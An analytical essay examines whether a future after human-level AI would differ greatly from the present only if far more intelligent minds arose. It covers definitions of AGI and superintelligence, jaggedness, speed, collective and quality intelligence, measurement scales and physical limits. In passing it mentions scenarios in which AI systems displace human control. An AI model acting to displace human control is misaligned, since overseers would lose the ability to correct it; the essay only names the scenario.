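# What could follow human-level AI, and how much of it depends on minds becoming far more intelligent

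## Human-level AI, enhanced people and the claim to be tested

Human-level artificial intelligence, more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI roughly as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks, such as reading a contract, planning a trip or learning a new job. The largest AI companies are trying to build it, and philosophers, economists and policy analysts disagree widely about what would follow if the companies succeed. Some think AI would spread much as the internet did, slowly enough for societies to adjust. Others foresee an economy staffed largely by copies of the same software, or a loss of human control over events. Still others look further ahead to superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

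The claim to be tested is that if nobody can produce minds far beyond today's human range, life after human-level AI will be much like life before it. Whether that is right depends on the meaning of several terms that writers on the subject use in different ways, beginning with "human-level".

### Where the human level lies

Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of artificial intelligence in *The Singularity*. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. For "AI++", Chalmers suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The first level covers a wide range, from systems that match an average person to systems that match the greatest living physicist.

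Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a system can be placed on the ladder without settling whether it is conscious or really understands anything. He does not count speed, so a mind that runs twice as fast but is otherwise unchanged stays at the same level. He also assumes that a single measure can rank every system, human or artificial. Many people dispute this, and later in the essay he shows how to restate the argument in terms of particular capacities, such as skill at programming.

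*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, puts the human level in nearly the same place, defining AGI as a system at median human level on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. This standard and Chalmers's mouse comparison are both much more demanding than the plain sense of superintelligence, which is a system far better than the best individuals. The paper adds that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, because no single person is an expert in everything.

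*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to test for human-level AI. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests. A system that scored above the sample's median on all ten faculties would match at least half of those people on each one. A system below the median on even one would probably struggle with some real-world work. The proposal is a protocol, and the paper concedes that several of the faculties, including attention and social cognition, still lack good tests.

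Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked, lists eight definitions in current use. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates are now out of date, but the 69-year gap between them is still instructive because being able to do all the work and actually doing it are different milestones.

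Present systems raise a similar problem. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has named continuous learning and memory among the abilities still missing. Brockman and Hassabis may disagree more about which shortcomings matter than about what the models can do.

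### Why the first human-level AI will be superhuman at much

AI systems do not approach the human level evenly. A model may perform like an expert on one task and fail at another that most people find easy, a pattern that researchers call jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

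z = (x − μ) / σ

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails people. Extreme values are capped, at 3 for instance, so that a task no human can do does not outweigh the rest.

Their worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. On a mathematics competition it scored 13.2, where expert humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. That gives a z-score of 1.99, or roughly the top 3 per cent. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41 per cent, where humans averaged 64.2 with a standard deviation of 22.8. That gives a z-score of −1.02, or roughly the bottom 16 per cent. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, beat the human average on both, and the standard deviation of the z-scores, which Morris and colleagues call the jaggedness index, fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Two tasks cannot establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to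 show the method.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across a wider range of abilities in the same period. In *A Definition of AGI*, they scored models on ten cognitive domains and put GPT-4 at 27 per cent of the human standard and GPT-5 at 57 per cent, though each model's scores varied widely across domains. They also warn that strengths can hide weaknesses, as when a model that looks things up quickly seems to have a memory that it lacks.

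Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, offers several causes of this unevenness in a 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but there is no quick way to check a business strategy. Some jobs, such as software projects, come with their context already written down, while others depend on knowing which official to call and which guidance document is out of date. In some settings, opponents try to make the system fail. Much work that looks purely mental, such as an experienced laboratory chemist's advice, also draws on physical experience. Toner thinks the unevenness may well last, but that AI could still overtake people at most or all things in the long run. Morris and colleagues allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its weaknesses.

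If a system counts as human-level only once it is at least ordinary at nearly everything, then it crosses the line when its weakest abilities catch up, and by that time its strongest will have been far above any human's for years. Genewein and colleagues also conclude that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks. Calling an AI "no smarter than people" therefore has to mean that it is no smarter overall. In November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence was here. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still could not drive themselves everywhere, a skill most seventeen-year-olds pick up in about 20 hours of practice. Musk was citing one of AI's strongest abilities and LeCun one of its weakest, though NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence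 Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) presents the exchange as a quarrel over whether superintelligence exists.

### Enhanced people

Minds beyond today's human range might also come from enhancing people. An enhanced human is a person whose cognitive ability has been raised by biological or technical means, such as embryo selection, gene editing or brain implants. Chalmers's broader list of methods includes drugs, surgery, education and even surrounding an ordinary brain with increasingly sophisticated tools.

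Enhancing people would raise average human ability, and with it the standard for human-level AI. Chalmers avoids this by fixing the baseline at current human standards. Genewein and colleagues do much the same, because people allowed to use any tool they can invent could match a superintelligence on every task by first building one. Chalmers also classes people with brain implants as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would count as AI+. That suits his argument but departs from ordinary usage, and it is simpler to call such a person an enhanced human and keep "AI" for machines.

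A brain emulation is hard to classify as either a person or a machine. It is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as the brain's owner would, and an emulation of an average person would be human-level AI. But Chalmers notes that past a certain point, emulating a brain more faithfully does not make the result more intelligent, so without some further discovery the method stops at the human level. Chalmers also doubts how far biological enhancement can go, because brains are slow and their architecture may impose other limits. Enhancement that keeps a biological core would probably be at best an early stage on the way to much greater intelligence.

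### Four senses of "possible"

Someone who says that minds far beyond the human range are possible may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that physics allows far more intelligent minds. Genewein and colleagues discuss limits from physics and the theory of computation that would apply even to a superintelligence, but a mind well within those limits may still be beyond our ability to build.

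A stronger sense is that such minds are technically achievable by methods that people or their machines could develop in practice. Chalmers describes two ways such minds could be physically possible but beyond the reach of any method. Human intelligence could be a local maximum, like a hilltop with no easy path to the higher hills around it. Or our ability to create intelligence could happen to run out just at the point of creating our equals. Both are coherent, but Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

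Money may also be an obstacle, because a method can work and still cost more than anyone can pay. The obstacles that Genewein and colleagues consider include training runs too expensive to justify and supplies of chips and energy that cannot grow fast enough.

Finally, people have to want to build superintelligence and go through with it. Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising a capacity to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war, simple disinclination or a deliberate ban could each be a defeater. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it is blurred, since a shortage of resources might count as either. The line between what is achievable and what is affordable is blurred in the same way. The ideas are still distinct, because a world that knows how to build superintelligence and forbids it differs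 from one in which nobody could ever find out how.

AI capability could plateau, or stop rising, because of failure in any of these four senses. The cases might look alike from the outside for decades.

Even a capability that someone achieves, pays for and pursues may take time to change anything. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it starts to affect jobs, productivity or security. They note that in American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, but caution that software spreads much faster than wiring.

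### The argument

Much of the thinking about life after human-level AI consists of scenarios and forecasts. A scenario is a coherent account of how events could unfold, meant to help with planning. A forecast gives the probability of an event or the date by which to expect it.

The tempting thought from the beginning can now be set out as an argument about the worth of such work:

1. Analysing what comes after human-level AI is worthwhile only if that period would differ greatly from the present.
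2. It would differ greatly only if minds far more intelligent than any human came to exist.
3. Such minds can exist only if large gains in intelligence are technically achievable.

Therefore, if large gains in intelligence are not technically achievable, the analysis is idle.

A large gain in intelligence is a rise in the quality of a single mind far beyond the best human. Running the same mind faster or in more copies does not count. "Technically achievable" has the sense given above, so the argument does not count against analysis in a world where large gains are technically achievable but too expensive or banned.

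The argument above is a reconstruction made for testing and should not be attributed to any particular author. It is easily confused with Chalmers's view that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace, is reason enough to think about the forms it might take. Chalmers treats the prospect of superintelligence as sufficient to make the analysis worthwhile, whereas the argument treats it as necessary, so a reader can accept Chalmers's view and still reject the argument.

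The reasoning is valid. Each premise gives a necessary condition for the item before it, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise. The conclusion is also conditional and leaves open whether large gains are achievable.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition. How nearly depends on what counts as a gain in intelligence, and on whether speed or numbers alone could ever produce a far better mind. The "if" in the conclusion concerns whether machines or people can go far beyond the present human range, and whether each improvement would make the next one easier. If the gains are achievable, the argument gives no reason to stop analysing.

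Any outcome that would transform the world without a superhuman mind would count against Premise 2. Possible examples are an economy of cheap human-level AI workers, the displacement of human control by systems no smarter than people, and the long stretches of history that might pass if large gains in intelligence came slowly or governments refused them. Readers can also test the premise against published scenarios by checking which ones still work with the superintelligence removed. Premise 1 concerns the value of analysis, and it fails if there is good reason to study a future only moderately different from the present.

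## Faster, more numerous or smarter: what a gain in intelligence is

A laboratory that wants more results can work faster, hire more people or find someone smarter. AI developers have the same options, but not all of them are gains in intelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Sotala restates the definitions in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* A speed superintelligence thinks faster than humans. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares the three to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones, and suggests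 that the collective form may be a means to the other two.

The differences are easiest to see if we start with a single researcher of average ability and change one thing at a time.

### One researcher at 100 times human speed

Suppose a brain emulation of this researcher runs at 100 times human speed. Ten years of thinking take about five weeks, and a forty-year career takes about five months. To the emulation, a teacup that slips off a table seems to take 45 seconds to reach the floor.

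Bostrom imagines much higher speeds in a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A factor of 100 is small next to the gap in hardware speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, according to the extract from Bostrom's book in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. That is a ratio of ten million. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, allows a thousand transistor operations in a row for every neural spike and still arrives at a factor of 10,000. These ratios compare components, however, and nobody yet has the software that would use that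 speed to run a researcher faster.

Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, and the fast researcher shows why someone might agree. Given the same problem and evidence, the fast researcher reaches the same conclusion as the original and makes the same mistakes, only sooner. If the original would not have had an idea in a thousand years, the fast researcher still will not have it after ten.

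Colleagues who saw only the fast researcher's published results would see a decade of progress every five weeks and might well call it genius. Chalmers grants that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Speed helps less when the work depends on physical processes that can't be hurried. Waiting a month for a cell culture to grow would feel like eight years to the fast researcher.

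### A million copies of the same researcher

A million copies of a researcher, each working at normal speed, could finish a million separate one-day tasks in a day, while a single researcher working 100 times faster would need 27 years. But if the work is a ten-year chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, the copies still need ten years and the fast researcher needs five weeks.

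*Superintelligence 5* gives an everyday example. Someone who thinks and acts ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because it can do the parts of a job in turn and loses nothing to communication. To be comparable to a million copies, however, a mind would have to run a million times faster.

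Copies would also lack some of the weaknesses of a human organisation. The extract in AI Impacts describes a "copy clan" whose members share a goal and so avoid conflicts of purpose. It also describes a population of a billion copies that pool everything they have learned every hour. But copies of one researcher start with the same blind spots, whereas a scientific field can draw on people who disagree.

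Human organisations are the nearest thing to a collective superintelligence today, but Bostrom does not count them as one. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he argued that companies and the scientific community are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he accepted that a superintelligence could be collective, but according to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group.

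Genewein and colleagues avoid the question of individuals and groups by setting a very high bar, the ten-year effort of tens of thousands of experts, and they allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. Over ten years, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work. A million copies of our researcher would match that in about ten weeks, while the single researcher at 100 times speed would need 2,000 years. So the copies can do more work than the experts without any of them being especially clever. They may still achieve less, because the standard is the best result the experts could reach under any division of labour, and that could depend on an idea from their most gifted member that a million average researchers might never have.

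It is unclear how much adding more minds speeds up science. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The commenter blamed limited attention, since researchers can read only so many papers. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and one who worked on graphene said each experiment in the field had to be harder than the last. The figures are informal, and both explanations could be true. A million copied minds that share memories might escape a shortage of attention, but they would face the same hard problems as everyone else.

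### One mind that grasps what no human could

The last case, a smarter mind, is the hardest to describe because we have only human intelligence ourselves, so Bostrom draws his examples from less intelligent minds. As Sotala explains, some animals never reach human abilities even after intense training by people. They have the same chances to observe and learn as humans, but they cannot use what they observe to work out which actions would succeed. This suggests a rough test of quality, which is whether one mind can learn something that another cannot when both have the same evidence and ample time.

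Bostrom thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to form an intuitive sense of what a superintelligence could do, but the extract in AI Impacts offers two hints. Human working memory holds four or five items at a time. A mind that held far more might grasp at a glance complex relationships that people can only work through by slow calculation. People also recognise objects without effort, despite the enormous computation involved, because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. A mind with equally good machinery for engineering or business strategy might immediately see answers that human experts have to reason out.

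One objection is that quality of this kind is just speed. Bostrom points out in a note that people can solve any problem a computer can, because anyone with enough time and paper could carry out the steps of any program by hand. This is true in principle, but at one step a second, a program of a thousand trillion steps would take about 32 million years. The person following it would also be acting as hardware for another mind, and might not understand the result. Chalmers similarly notes, in a reply to his critics, that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence even though they may all have the same computational power in the theoretical sense.

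Results alone often don't show whether a mind has more insight or has just made more attempts. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI model produced in 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. The proofs are correct however the model found them. To tell whether the model had more insight, we would need to know how many attempts each proof took and whether a patient mathematician could have found it the same way.

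*Superintelligence 5* reports another of Bostrom's arguments, which seems to make the distinction less important. The three forms differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually build the others, so in the long run they can all do the same things. This holds only if minds of much higher quality are technically achievable. If they are not, even a million fast researchers could never build one, and the difference between the forms would be permanent.

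### Which digital advantages raise quality

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which increase with computing power. Most of them make digital minds faster or more numerous.

Faster input and output let a language model take in several books in seconds, which saves time but may not improve understanding. Genewein and colleagues cite Lawrence's argument that human understanding benefits from how slowly people take in and pass on information, because this forces them to build compact, abstract models of the world. A machine without that limit might never acquire such models. Training on human writing seems to supply some human abstractions, but whether it supplies enough is an open question.

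A digital mind can also move between machines, perhaps even while it is running, and its owner can copy it with its memories intact. Moving to a better computer may make it faster or cheaper to run, and copying it produces more minds, but neither makes it think better. Copying does make experiments easy, though. In Bostrom's example, a researcher adds neurons to one region of a brain emulation to see what happens, which would be far harder in a living brain. If the altered copy turns out better, it can replace the original.

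Internal processing speed is harder to classify. Doing the same steps sooner is only a gain in speed. Under a deadline, though, a faster mind can check more alternatives and follow longer chains of reasoning, so its answers improve, just as a chess player does better with an hour for each move than with a minute. Those answers can be no better than what the same mind would have reached at its old speed with unlimited time.

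Larger working memory is the best candidate for raising quality, for the reason Bostrom gives, and shared experience is the next best. If every copy can learn from what all the others have done, each will know more than a person could learn in a lifetime. A doctor with the memories of ten million consultations would recognise diseases that most doctors never see. Some would call this knowledge rather than intelligence, but the distinction makes little difference on a purely behavioural measure such as Chalmers's. However, watching another agent's decisions does not always teach a system how to decide, and Bostrom expects the first brain emulations to be unable to swap memories because they would store them in different formats.

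Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will stop improving around the human level, at least if we count what groups of AI systems can do together. A large enough collective of human-level systems could prove them right even if no single system ever surpassed the best human.

### Putting intelligence on a scale

The best-known attempt at a general measure of intelligence comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. According to Sotala, they based this definition on a collection of 70 earlier ones.

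Their formal version scores an agent across every task whose rules a computer program could describe. In each task, the agent repeatedly acts, sees what happens and receives a reward. Its Legg-Hutter score is the total reward it can expect in a task, averaged over all the tasks, with more weight given to those that a shorter program can describe. To score well, an agent has to work out from few observations what kind of world it is in and which actions bring reward there.

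The tasks pause until the agent makes its next move, so the time it spends thinking does not affect its score. Our researcher at 100 times human speed would score the same as the original. A million copies acting as a single agent would score higher only if their joint decisions were better than one researcher's. Sotala therefore thinks a superintelligence by this definition would most likely be a quality superintelligence.

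The score is useless as a practical test because no computer can calculate it. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use it only as an informal guide and acknowledge other weaknesses. A system's average performance across all computable worlds may be a poor measure of its usefulness in the actual one, and the weights depend partly on the programming language used to describe the tasks.

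Researchers also disagree about what to measure. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new abilities. By this definition, if two systems have the same skills, the one that learned them with less data and computation is more intelligent.

Ord then raises a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on how to rank systems from least to most intelligent. A ranking does not supply the numbers, and the choice of numbers can determine whether progress looks steady or explosive. His example is the Elo rating used in chess. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so that a lead of d points corresponds to odds of

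odds of winning = 10^(d/400)

Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Leaving draws aside, the figures are:

| Elo lead over a fixed opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Suppose a chess program moves down one row of this table every five years. Its Elo rating rises linearly, its odds grow exponentially, and its share of games won has almost stopped rising by the third row, although all three describe the same games. Ord observes that people who say chess programs are improving only linearly could just as well say they are improving exponentially.

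Measures of general AI progress have the same problem. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, grows about tenfold a year. If capability rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase, it grows linearly. If it rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Whether two improvements are the same size therefore depends on the scale used to measure them, even though what a system can do after each one is a matter of fact. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, add another distortion, because their scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and so must level off even if the models keep getting better.

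In one of Ord's examples, a system's mean time between failures goes to infinity while its reliability only reaches 100 per cent. Engineers often rate machines by mean time between failures. A system that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right fails about once in every ten tasks. At 99 per cent it fails about once in a hundred, and at 99.9 per cent about once in a thousand. At 100 per cent it never fails, so the mean time between failures is infinite.

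Ord applies this to the time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. He argues that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems might solve much harder problems.

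Chalmers met the same difficulty when he argued for an intelligence explosion. He concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore uses only scales that fit our intuitive sense of what far greater intelligence would be. This leaves some vagueness, but whatever the scale, we can describe a large gain without measuring it, by saying what a system can do that the best human cannot. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse and DeepMind's with ten years of expert work both do this, though DeepMind's also includes gains from working faster or in greater numbers.

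### If intelligence is not one thing

Some critics reject the idea of a scale of intelligence because they think there is no single quantity to measure. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor called g. Others regard g as a statistical artefact. Even if g is real in humans, the same abilities need not go together in machines, and the uneven abilities of current models show that they often do not.

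Chalmers replies that his argument works without a general notion of intelligence. It requires an ability that helps create systems with more of that ability, and a link between the ability and something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Programming is a plausible candidate, since a system that programs well may be able to write one that programs better. If programming ability rises sharply and scientific reasoning rises with it, the result matters whether or not anyone calls it intelligence.

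Chalmers expects gains in programming to carry over to some abilities better than others, and he doubts they would carry over directly to a capacity for happiness. He suggests that a brilliant designer could partly make up for this by building systems with abilities it lacks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that any measure devised by humans will be centred on humans. Chalmers answers that such a measure will at least capture something humans care about.

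I find Chalmers's reply convincing as a defence of his own argument.

The drawback is that "a large gain in intelligence" becomes separate claims about programming, persuasion, scientific judgement and so on, each needing its own evidence.

### What "depends on gains in intelligence" can mean

On the strictest reading, an outcome depends on gains in intelligence if it requires a single mind that can understand or devise things the best human could not, even with unlimited time. "Large gain in intelligence" has this meaning in the argument being tested, so the fast researcher and the million copies do not count.

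A looser reading counts everything that a system or group of systems can get done, so being faster or more numerous also counts as a gain. On this reading, human-level AI would bring large gains as soon as there was enough hardware to run it quickly or in many copies, and there would be little point in asking what happens if such gains prove unachievable. Ord separates the two readings when he discusses growth. He says that models in which AI becomes more efficient at research of human quality describe a "labour explosion", and that a true intelligence explosion would be something more.

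Human history suggests how large the looser kind of gain can be. In his exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Chalmers accepts that the intelligence of human communities may have grown over the past 100,000 years by as much as the gap between a mouse and a person. Language, writing, larger populations and better institutions can explain much of that growth without any comparable change in individual brains.

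An outcome may also depend on one particular ability. For example, a system that was better than any person at finding flaws in software could threaten power grids even if it were mediocre at most other things. In such cases, it is useful to ask which ability the outcome requires and how far it must exceed human skill.

The argument under test is easy to accept if "a gain in intelligence" changes meaning partway through. It is plausible that the world will change greatly only if far more thinking gets done, but this is a claim about the total amount of thinking. It is nearly true by definition that a single mind far beyond the best human requires a large gain in quality. Connecting the two claims requires showing that more thinking of ordinary human quality could not bring about such a change on its own.

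## Whether machines can become much more intelligent than people

The argument under test matters only if large gains in intelligence are out of reach. A full case for thinking that they are, and that AI will stop at about the human level, needs three steps:

1. There is a limit to how intelligent anything can be.
2. The most capable humans are already close to it.
3. The limit holds for groups of AI systems as well as for single ones.

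Therefore AI will plateau near the human level.

The third step is needed to conclude that AI as a whole will stop at what people can do, because a million human-level systems working together might do more. The first two steps are enough to rule out a large gain in intelligence, which means a better single mind.

"Limit" is also ambiguous. Ord distinguishes conceptual limits, which would hold whatever anyone built, from practical ones, which depend on the chips, data and methods that developers have.

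### What physics and logic forbid

The first step is true. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, and the physical ones are the easiest to put numbers on. No signal travels faster than light. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bremermann's limit caps computation at roughly 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold, which is around 10⁴² bits for an object like a brain.

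The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at Landauer's minimum is enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. It has about 86 billion neurons, each with up to about 10,000 connections. If every neuron fired at its top rate of 200 times a second, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ signals would cross those connections each second. By this rough estimate, the same energy could support about 40,000 times as many elementary steps. One signal may count as more than one bit operation, and extra steps make a mind more intelligent only if it uses them well. Still, energy clearly does not limit minds to the human level.

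Other limits concern time, matter and ignorance. Experiments on living things or economies take as long as the thing being studied takes to respond, unless someone can simulate it accurately. Manufacturing takes time and energy. No instrument is perfectly precise, so any mind will be partly ignorant of its situation.

Computation also has limits. Even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because that would require an exhaustive search through too many possible games. Yet chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly, because good approximations take far less computation than exact solutions. Genewein and colleagues conclude that limits of this kind can be true but of little use for predicting what a superintelligence could do. A proof that some problem has no good approximate solution either would matter in practice, but theorists have few such proofs.

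Some supposed limits are also unproved. Many results about hard problems depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. In 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of it.

Logic limits every reasoner that works by computation. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some truths cannot be proved within a given formal system, and the halting problem implies that no program can predict, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop. Human mathematicians presumably face the same limits. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, and has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. If human understanding also depends on that physics, machines might stop improving before they reach human level.

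On Legg and Hutter's formal measure, intelligence has an upper limit, which is the score of AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI begins with every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express. A hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI revises the weights as observations come in and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more computing power. The cruder ones need so much more power for each gain that they are useless in practice. Nothing in the theory suggests that people are near the upper limit.

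### Ceilings on what developers can build

Practical limits are a more serious threat to progress. Developers may run short of money, energy or training data, and hardware or algorithms may stop improving. The kind of system they started with may also have a limit that they can't overcome by refining it.

Early progress reveals little about where any of these ceilings lie. Ord gives the standard equation for a quantity A that feeds its own growth but has a ceiling K:

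dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k(1 − A/K). When A is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, it grows at 99 per cent of the rate it would have with no ceiling. At 10 per cent of the ceiling it grows at 90 per cent of that rate, and at half the ceiling it grows at 50 per cent. Someone who sees steady growth can infer only that the ceiling is not close. If this equation described AI and the ceiling were at the human level, progress would slow well before AI reached that level. Real ceilings can be more abrupt, as when a supply of data runs out.

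Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text to train on later this decade. Models can write more text, but training each generation on the unfiltered output of the last can make models worse. A more promising method is to have a model use extra computing power on hard problems, then train its successor on the improved answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way. It searched ahead for better moves than its first guess, learned to guess those moves directly, and then searched again starting from its improved guesses. It became far stronger than any human without studying human games. But the rules of each game determined who had won, and most real-life problems have no rules that settle whether an answer is right.

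More computing power may also stop helping. A system that considered every possible explanation of its data would never finish, so designers build in assumptions that narrow the search, but these can put some discoveries out of reach. According to Genewein and colleagues, extra computing power then yields less and less, and only a new idea will restart progress. They report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not yet enough even for human-level AI. Models still have trouble learning continually and making robust decisions in interactive settings. It is unclear whether developers can add these abilities to present systems or will have to build different ones.

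Most of these ceilings have no particular connection with human ability. A shortage of chips or electricity, for example, could stop AI progress well below the human level or well above it. Only the ceiling on data gives a reason to expect a plateau near the human level, because the data come from people.

### The argument from an unpredictable world

Another defense of the second step is that greater intelligence soon stops being useful. Sotala (2017) attributes this argument to Anderson and Lawrence. They argue that because the world is so unpredictable, looking further ahead means weighing an exponentially growing number of possibilities. Past some point, a more intelligent mind would spend vastly more effort to make slightly better predictions.

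Weather forecasting is the usual example. Forecasters can measure only a small part of the atmosphere, and errors in the first measurements grow with time. Suppose the errors double every two days. If the initial error is e and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, the forecast is good for

T = 2 × log₂(E / e) days

Halving the initial error in a weather forecast extends its useful range by two days, and making the error a thousand times smaller extends it by only about twenty. Better reasoning about the same measurements soon stops helping, because those measurements don't contain the missing information. Forecasting human societies involves similar difficulties.

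Sotala accepts that these limits are real but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. How much room for improvement remains depends partly on what makes some people better at prediction than others, so Sotala turns to research on expertise. Skilled people seldom compare every option, because practice has taught them which few features of a situation matter. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who ordered a crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was strangely hot and quiet and did not respond to water. Moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement that the lieutenant had not known about. At first the lieutenant could not explain the order and attributed it to extrasensory perception.

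Skill of this kind develops only where the world is fairly regular and people soon learn whether they were right. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters and chess masters among the experts who perform well. He listed stockbrokers among those who perform badly, along with intelligence analysts, who may never find out whether a judgement was correct.

Yet some people do much better than others even at political forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked volunteers to estimate the probabilities of events such as a missile launch or a president's departure. It scored their forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing earns 0.5. In the first year the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25, while the others scored 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07. Their forecasts for events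 300 days away were more accurate than other participants' forecasts for events 100 days away.

Some of the superforecasters divided only a few hours a day among many questions, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala infers that large gains in foresight do not always require an exponential increase in effort. People seem able to handle about three causes and six steps in a mental simulation, perhaps because human working memory is small. A machine could keep track of far more causes and steps.

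Superforecasters are human, so their record is evidence that most people fall well short of the limit of what can be predicted, but not that the best people do. Accuracy on geopolitical questions also falls towards chance for events three to five years away, as Anderson and Lawrence would expect. But what counts as unpredictable changes over time. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and forecasters then could not have known which of their failures were due to chaos and which to bad theory.

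### Why people are unlikely to be near the limit

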